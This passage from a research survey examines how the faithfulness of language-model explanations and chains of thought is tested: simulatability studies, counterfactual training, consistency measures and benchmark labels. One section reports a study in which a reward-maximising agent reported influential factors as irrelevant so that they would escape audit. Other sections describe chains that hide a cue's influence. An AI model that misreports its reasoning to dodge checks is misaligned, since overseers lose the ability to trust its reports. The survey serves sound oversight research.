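Another solution is to have the observer predict the answer to a different question. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes the two versions of the test. In forward simulation, the observer predicts the answer that the explanation was given for. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees a question, its answer and the explanation, then predicts the answer to an altered question. The observer can't tell just from the system's original "no" what it will say if the flight lands an hour earlier.

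### Predicting when a module network will fail

In *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) tested whether people could use a decision sequence to predict a system's failures. They compared two versions of a module network with MAC, a network that also works in steps but has no named modules. All three answered questions about computer-generated pictures of simple objects.

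Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, saw which words and which parts of the picture each network focused on at every step. In the first task, they also saw the answer and rated the clarity of the steps from 1 to 4, for 200 examples per network. In the second, they didn't see the answer and judged whether the network had got the question right. This task used 100 right and 100 wrong answers from each network, so guessing would score 50%. Hu and colleagues don't report how many people took part.

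| Network | Clarity | Correct predictions of success or failure | Network's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules, trained with expert programs | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 96.5% |
| Modules, trained on answers only | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 98.9% |

People found the modules much clearer, but the evidence that modules helped them predict failures is weak. People's predictions were reliably better than chance only for the version trained on answers alone, and its lead over MAC is small enough to be due to chance. The version with the clearest steps had the lowest prediction score. Hu and colleagues suspect that it had learned to imitate the experts' intuitive programs without solving the problems that way.

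Even 62.5% would be of limited use in practice, because this network fails on only 7% of questions. If people recognised successes and failures equally well, only about one in nine of the answers they flagged as failures would be wrong.

### Predicting answers to related questions

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied counterfactual simulation to free-text explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When asked whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered "yes" and explained that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader of that explanation would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it answered "no" to that question.

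The main measure, precision, is the share of related questions on which the model's answer matches what a reader would infer from the explanation, counting only questions that the explanation settles. A second measure, generality, measures how varied those questions are. On yes-or-no questions that combine several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Chains of thought were no more precise than post-hoc rationales. When the researchers made a model defend answers it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect bad explanations.

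Precision was almost uncorrelated with people's plausibility ratings (about 0.02), although the raters agreed with one another moderately well. Chen and colleagues did not measure how well readers could predict the model's answers without an explanation, so some of the 80% may come from readers who knew the correct answer and expected the model to know it too.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added this baseline and tested 18 more recent models. They divide the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

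$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. In the museum example it is (0.79 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70), or 30%.

The models answered yes-or-no questions based on records, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and responded to moral dilemmas. The altered question usually came from another real record that differed in one or two features, which avoids the odd sentences that inserting random words produces. Five observer models, most of them also among the 18 tested, predicted the answers to 7,000 altered questions with and without the explanations.

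On average, every model's explanations raised the observers' accuracy. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. NSG was lowest on the moral dilemmas (6.0%) and highest on diabetes (42.8%). The conclusion was the same when chains of thought replaced the explanations written for users.

An explanation can also look bad because the model is inconsistent. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a model may answer the same question differently on different runs, so a single mismatch doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful. Mayne and colleagues estimated the size of this effect for Qwen3-32B, whose explanations had an NSG of 35.6%. An observer that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached 77.8%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of the gap between 35.6% and a perfect score.

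Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. The researchers take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves.

For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations. In every family, an outside model's explanation provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit, even though that model had no access to the process that produced the answer. Most of the benefit may come from having a sensible argument for the answer, which helps because different models weigh the facts in similar ways. The remaining advantage of a model's own explanations shows that they contain some information specific to that model. This information doesn't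 have to come from introspection, since a model that generates a new argument for its answer may emphasise the same facts that influenced the answer.

### Helpful on average and misleading in one case

Explanations can improve predictions on average even if many of them mislead. In the museum example, the explanation could correct 16 of the observer's predictions and make 7 others wrong, which also gives a net gain of 9. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for the large commercial models they list.

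One case involved a car that would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle can't explain both choices. On average, though, GPT-5.2's explanations helped observers predict its behaviour.

An explanation that gives the wrong reason can still support good predictions. Suppose the museum system answers "no" whenever the closing time is before 16:00, but its explanation describes the bus times. If the closing-time rule and the bus-time calculation agree on 85 of 100 related questions, an observer who believes the explanation and does the arithmetic will predict 85 answers correctly. The explanation is unfaithful even in those 85 cases. Only questions on which the two methods disagree can reveal this, so the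 result of a simulation test depends heavily on which questions the researchers choose.

### Training models to be predictable

Researchers can use an observer's success at predicting a model's behaviour from its explanations as a reward in training. Hase and colleagues tried this in 2020, with mostly inconclusive results. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, got better results with larger models.

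In one version of the method, the original question contains a cue, such as the user's opinion, and the altered question is the same without the cue. An observer reads the model's chain of thought for the original question and predicts the model's answer to the altered one. If the prediction is wrong, the model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite the chain, usually to state that the cue influenced it. Training then makes the successful rewrite more likely and the original chain less likely. The method penalises the model only for chains that mislead the observer about cues, not for following them.

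On the sentence pairs used in e-SNLI, the observer detected 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed gpt-oss-120b's answer before the model was trained, and 87% afterwards. After training, false alarms occurred in fewer than 3% of the other cases. This low rate matters because a model that attributed every answer to the cue would also have made detection easy. In one example, the trained model argued that eating a husband's last doughnut was unacceptable, then wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view and gave the opposite answer.

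The improvement extended to cues the model had not seen in training, but not to all kinds of cue. Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B separately on cues against an option, such as labels marking it as incorrect. A combined measure of detections and false alarms rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option.

Another version of the method, which used general changes to the question such as replacing "most" with "least", raised the observer's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four main datasets, the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict even without the chain. Training on either cues or general changes did not help with the other. The method is therefore good at teaching models to report a familiar kind of influence, but there is little evidence that it makes them better at explaining themselves in general.

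### Rewards that encourage models to hide factors

Rewarding accurate explanations can backfire if the explanation affects how closely anyone checks it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied models that report a number from 0 to 1 for each factor in a question. The number should match the factor's influence $\Delta_j$, the chance that replacing the factor changes the answer. An auditor estimates $\Delta_j$ by trying $n$ replacements and penalises the model by the squared difference between its report $p_j$ and the estimate. The expected penalty for a factor the auditor checks is

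$$(p_j - \Delta_j)^2 + \frac{\Delta_j(1-\Delta_j)}{n}$$

The second term comes from the noise in the estimate and remains even if the model's report is exactly right. Suppose that changing the closing time changes the museum answer half the time and that the auditor tries three replacements. A truthful report of 0.5 then has an expected penalty of 0.25/3, or about 0.08, while a report of 0 has one of about 0.33. The truthful report is therefore better for the model if the auditor checks factors regardless of the report. But an auditor with a limited budget may concentrate on the factors that the model reports as important, in which case a factor reported as 0 goes unchecked and adds no penalty.

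Zhang and colleagues calculated which reports would earn a simulated agent the most reward, using measurements from five language models on four sets of questions. When audits depended on the reports, the agent reported 36.9% of factors as having no influence in order to avoid scrutiny. Reserving 10% of the audit budget for checks that did not depend on the report made about 98% of the agent's reports truthful. A bonus for every reported factor did not solve the problem, because the agent then exaggerated the influence of factors that had none.

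This incentive requires noise. A factor that always or never changes the answer costs nothing to report truthfully, so hiding it brings no advantage. (In the paper's own hiring example, every factor is of this kind, so hiding them all would only equal the truthful score.)

The language models behaved as predicted mainly when Zhang and colleagues showed them the payoff for each possible report. When given only a description of the audit rule, the models adapted much less. The study is therefore more a warning about how to design rewards than evidence that current models hide factors on their own. Hase and Potts's training avoids the problem because it checks every example, regardless of which factors the chain of thought mentions.

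### Faithful records that don't help

A completely faithful explanation can be useless for prediction. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model's raw weights, the numbers that determine everything it computes. The weights are perfectly faithful, but no person could use them to predict an answer. Long traces have a milder form of the same problem. The traces that Lee and colleagues divided up averaged almost 200 steps, so a reader might miss the few that matter even if every step were faithful.

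A short record may not help either, because it covers only one run. Faithful CoT's code shows exactly how the solver reached "no" for the museum question, and anyone can calculate what the solver would return with a different landing time. But the language model writes new code for each question, so the old code can't show whether the next translation will be right.

### Confidence and usefulness

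Reading a model's explanation can make people more confident in their predictions without making them much more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 predictions in each condition, that is about 14 more correct predictions, which could easily be chance.

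Language models acting as observers gained more from the explanations, by about 30 points for a weaker observer and 15 for a stronger one. The models matched the human participants' predictions only about 60% of the time, so a model's gain is a poor predictor of how much people would gain. Neither kind of observer did clearly better with chains of thought than with post-hoc rationales.

The participants' notes help explain the small gain. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. At other times, a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. After noticing that an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

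An explanation can also be useful without helping anyone predict the system. QED's explanations helped people spot wrong answers even though the researchers had added them by hand, and the annotators who preferred Entailer's proofs were judging arguments, not predicting answers. A system can also behave badly even when its explanation makes it predictable. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb", and accurately reports this. The rule is poor, but anyone who knows it can predict that the model will refuse a history student's question about the atomic bomb and answer a dangerous request that avoids the word.

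## Testing the faithfulness tests

Different tests often give conflicting results for the same model, and sometimes for the same chain of thought. Researchers could find out which tests to trust by trying them on cases where they already know how the model reached its answer, but such cases are rare. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) points out that every existing measure is only a proxy when there is no known process to compare it with.

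Even versions of the same test can disagree. Young reports that three automatic classifiers gave disclosure rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same chains. For the professor's hint, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

### Self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that most faithfulness tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, meaning how well a model's outputs fit together. The tests change some text and compare the model's outputs, without examining how the model produced them. Parcalabescu and Frank consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could use separate computations for its answer and its explanation and still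 produce outputs that agree.

They ran the existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks. For two of the models, the table gives the share of chains that passed each test on 100 sentence pairs from e-SNLI.

| Test | An unchanged answer counts as | Llama 2 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a hint | pass | 1% | 100% |
| Reword the chain | pass | 47% | 100% |
| Cut the chain short | fail | 53% | 0% |
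| Add a mistake | fail | 58% | 0% |
| Replace the chain with dots | fail | 57% | 0% |

GPT-2's scores look contradictory but have a single cause, which is that it hardly ever changed its answer.

Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure that needs no edits to the question. It estimates how much each word of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then calculates how similar the two patterns are. They say that this, too, measures self-consistency. A museum system could still score well if it relied on the closing time for its answer and mentioned it in an unrelated argument.

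Their criticism is stronger for tests of whether an explanation names the real influences than for tests that edit a written step. If the edit changes the answer, that is direct evidence of causal faithfulness. It's also debatable whether self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness, since a model that recalls different facts in two conversations can contradict itself and still be faithful in both.

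Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that self-consistency is worth training for in its own right. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can miss a model that gives different answers to users with different opinions. They propose a function $\phi$ that scores a whole group of questions $x$ and answers $y$ together, for instance 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they aren't. Training then tries to maximise its expected value,

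$$\mathbb{E}\,[\phi(x_1,\dots,x_n,\,y_1,\dots,y_n)],$$

alongside an ordinary training objective. Without the ordinary objective, a model could satisfy many constraints trivially, for example by answering "no" to everything.

The paper treats faithful self-description as a special case. If a model states that it would refuse one request but not another, its behaviour should match. Training can remove a mismatch by changing either the description or the behaviour. Either change makes the description accurate, but only changing the description teaches the model to report what it already does. The paper also cites an experiment in which consistency training made models more inclined to agree with users, so a more consistent model isn't necessarily a better one.

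### Editing what a model knows

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) build cases where they know which explanation is faithful. They take two copies of a model and give one the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher and the other the false fact that she is a lawyer. When asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both copies should answer "no", but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is a faithful explanation for the first copy and an unfaithful one for the second.

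A faithfulness test scores both explanations for the same copy, and a good test should give the faithful one a higher score. Zaman and Srivastava call a test's success rate its causal diagnosticity. With $N$ pairs of explanations, it is

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is 1 if the faithful explanation scores higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it scores lower. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

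The study covers simple facts, analogies, object counting and multi-step questions. No test was best on every task and model, but replacing the explanation with dots was the most reliable overall. Tests that measure changes in the model's confidence generally did better than those that give only a pass or fail, but were sometimes sensitive to noise.

The dots may succeed for a simple reason. The score is the fall in the model's confidence when dots replace the explanation. Since the dots contain nothing from either explanation, confidence after the replacement should be about the same for both, and the explanation that makes the model more confident in "no" should score higher. A model that has just learned that Rihanna is a researcher may be more confident after reading a sentence that agrees with this. This effect wouldn't help to detect the museum rationale, which contains only true statements.

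The method also depends on the edits working. The main editing method puts the new fact in the prompt, and the researchers supply explanations written to match the edits, so they have to assume that the model relied on the new fact. In a preprint of the study, Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable to each edited model than the other one. It nearly always was for simple facts, but less than half the time for analogies, where an edit might deny that Paris is the capital of France. Scores on the analogies are therefore weak evidence of how well any test works.

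### Labels from expert readers

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected over 1,000 chains of thought for *FaithCoT-Bench* from four models, on questions about logic, facts, mathematics and biology. Two experts labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful. They first worked separately, then discussed cases where they disagreed or were unsure, and finally checked each other's labels. Kappa for the final labels was between 0.81 and 0.97, but it was measured after the experts' discussion, and the team discarded any case they couldn't settle.

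The experts could not observe how the models reached their answers, so they looked for eight signs in the text. The most common were skipped steps and one-sided selection of evidence. These signs may well be related to unfaithfulness, but a chain can skip a step because the model skipped it too, and a smooth argument for an answer the model had already chosen may show none of the signs.

Shen and colleagues used the labels to compare eleven ways of detecting unfaithful chains. The table gives some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

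| Detector | Logic | Facts | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.4 | 42.7 | 37.4 | 43.8 |
| Removing steps | 27.6 | 50.4 | 46.2 | 37.0 |
| Adding mistakes | 47.9 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 51.6 |
| Language model judging each step | 59.4 | 67.3 | 70.3 | 69.2 |
| Language model judging the whole chain | 77.7 | 69.7 | 67.8 | 79.2 |

A language-model judge had the highest score in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and subject. Part of this advantage may come from the labels, since the experts who assigned them worked from the text, as the judges did. A judge that reads the text the way the experts do will agree with them even where they are wrong about the model.

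Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, found that the labels are also closely tied to whether the answer was correct. In the version of the dataset they used, 69% of the unfaithful chains had wrong answers. The table gives AUCs for 633 chains from two open models. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | All chains | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
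|---|---|---|---|
| Calling every wrong answer unfaithful | 0.696 | – | – |
| Removing steps | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |

Calling every wrong answer unfaithful did better than any of the tests except the judge. This shows how much a detector could gain just by recognising mistakes, although the rule itself isn't usable as a detector because it requires the correct answer. The experts may have known which answers were wrong when they labelled the chains.

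### Passing one test and failing another

Removing steps did worse than chance, so chains that looked faithful by this test were more likely to have an "unfaithful" label. The test averages how far the probability of the answer $a$ changes when researchers remove each of the $T$ steps:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big|\,P(a \mid \text{chain}) - P(a \mid \text{chain without step } i)\,\big|$$

Suppose a model can do the bus calculation without writing anything down. Its chain still has three accurate sentences: the bus leaves at 15:00, it arrives at 15:40, and the museum will be closed. With the full chain, the model gives "no" a probability of 0.98. Removing only the first sentence lowers the probability to 0.97, removing only the second leaves it at 0.98, and removing only the third lowers it to 0.95. The average change is about 0.01, so the chain fails the test.

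A researcher then moves the landing an hour earlier and asks an observer who has read the chain to predict the new answer. The observer works out an arrival time of 14:40 and predicts "yes". The model also answers "yes", so the chain passes this simulation test. A system that answered "no" to every question with a closing time before 16:00 would have failed it.

The two results are compatible. Removing steps tested causal faithfulness, or whether the answer depended on each written sentence. The simulation tested whether the explanation helps predict the model's behaviour, which is evidence of explanatory faithfulness, though one correct prediction is weak evidence.

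The test ranked the chains the wrong way round. Among chains with correct answers, the average change was 0.230 for those labelled faithful and 0.405 for those labelled post-hoc. Angdembay and colleagues think this happened because a model that has really solved a problem can recover from a missing step, whereas a rationalisation may depend closely on its exact text.

To check this without human labels, they took mathematics problems that a model had got wrong and hinted at the correct answer. They kept the chains where the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint, and compared them with chains for problems it had solved unaided. Removing steps again did worse than chance at telling the two groups apart, with an AUC of 0.389 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.251 for Qwen-2.5-7B. However, when they asked Llama the hinted problems again without the hint, it solved 59% of them, so the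 hint may not have been the reason for every switch. The unaided chains also came from problems the model could already solve, so its answers were likely to stay the same when a step was removed.

The same study suggests that some artificial cases are poor substitutes for natural ones. Angdembay and colleagues gave models the correct answer and told them to justify it. Probes could distinguish the resulting chains from genuine solutions in all seven models. But in the two models the researchers checked further, these probes didn't reliably recognise the chains that experts had labelled unfaithful. Probes trained on the hinted chains did somewhat better, depending on the model and the kind of question. The instructed chains may be unlike natural rationalisations, as the researchers conclude, but the experts' labels could also be wrong.

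### Judging which steps mattered

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compared language-model judges with a measured effect instead of a reader's opinion. They stopped a chain of thought after each step, had the model continue from there 50 times, and recorded how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step $a$ is its "advantage",

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

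where $V(s)$ is the probability of reaching that answer from the text $s$ before the step, and $Q(s,a)$ is the probability once the step is added. In one chain, two steps both began with the suggestion that the model might have made an error. The first left the probability unchanged, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it clearly changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. In chains from Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off, only about 2% of steps on mathematics problems were consequential. They asked judge models with up to 32 billion parameters to rate the importance of every step. On a measure that rewards ranking consequential steps first, the best judge scored 0.065. Random ranking would score about 0.02, and a repeat measurement of the same steps would score about 0.6.

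Training models specifically for this task raised the score to 0.28–0.30 for chains with wrong answers, but only to 0.065–0.10 for chains with right ones. Part of the success on wrong answers may come from an easy pattern, since the consequential step was often the one where the model stated its final answer.

These results are good evidence that judges of this size can't reliably tell from the text where the outcome was decided. They don't show that the model didn't use the other steps. If the model always reaches "no" on the museum question, every step has an advantage of zero, even if the model works out 15:40 each time and needs it for the comparison. Du and colleagues make the same point about logic problems, where a step can be logically necessary and still have no advantage. A judge could therefore be marked wrong for correctly identifying a necessary step.

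### Bottleneck systems as reference cases

A system with an enforced bottleneck could provide more certain reference cases, because its design determines what the answer can depend on. In Faithful CoT, for example, a test of causal faithfulness should give a high score to the line of code that adds the wait and zero to a comment, which the solver skips. Researchers could also build two versions of the museum table that look identical and check that a test distinguishes the one whose comparison step receives only the recorded times from the one whose comparison step also receives the question.

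The benchmarks by Zaman and Srivastava, Shen and colleagues, and Angdembay and colleagues use ordinary language models and don't include systems meant to be faithful by construction. In 2023, Parcalabescu and Frank noted that developers of such systems had mostly not measured how faithful the systems were. They named Radhakrishnan and colleagues as an exception, but that team used the tests to compare designs and didn't use the designs to check whether the tests were accurate.

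Viteri and colleagues come closer. They damaged chains to check their training method, and models that couldn't see the question lost more accuracy than models that could. This result also shows that damaging a chain can reveal a bottleneck that researchers already know is there.

A test that works on a system like Faithful CoT might still fail on a language model. A reasoning model often corrects a wrong number by recalculating it from the question. A solver can't do this, so trying a test on it would not reveal one of the main weaknesses of tests that edit the trace. Models with Markovian training would be a more realistic check because they can still repair some errors within the chain. In both cases, the known part of the process begins with the finished record. The design can't establish whether a hint influenced that record, so researchers can't use either kind of system to check a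 test for undisclosed hints.
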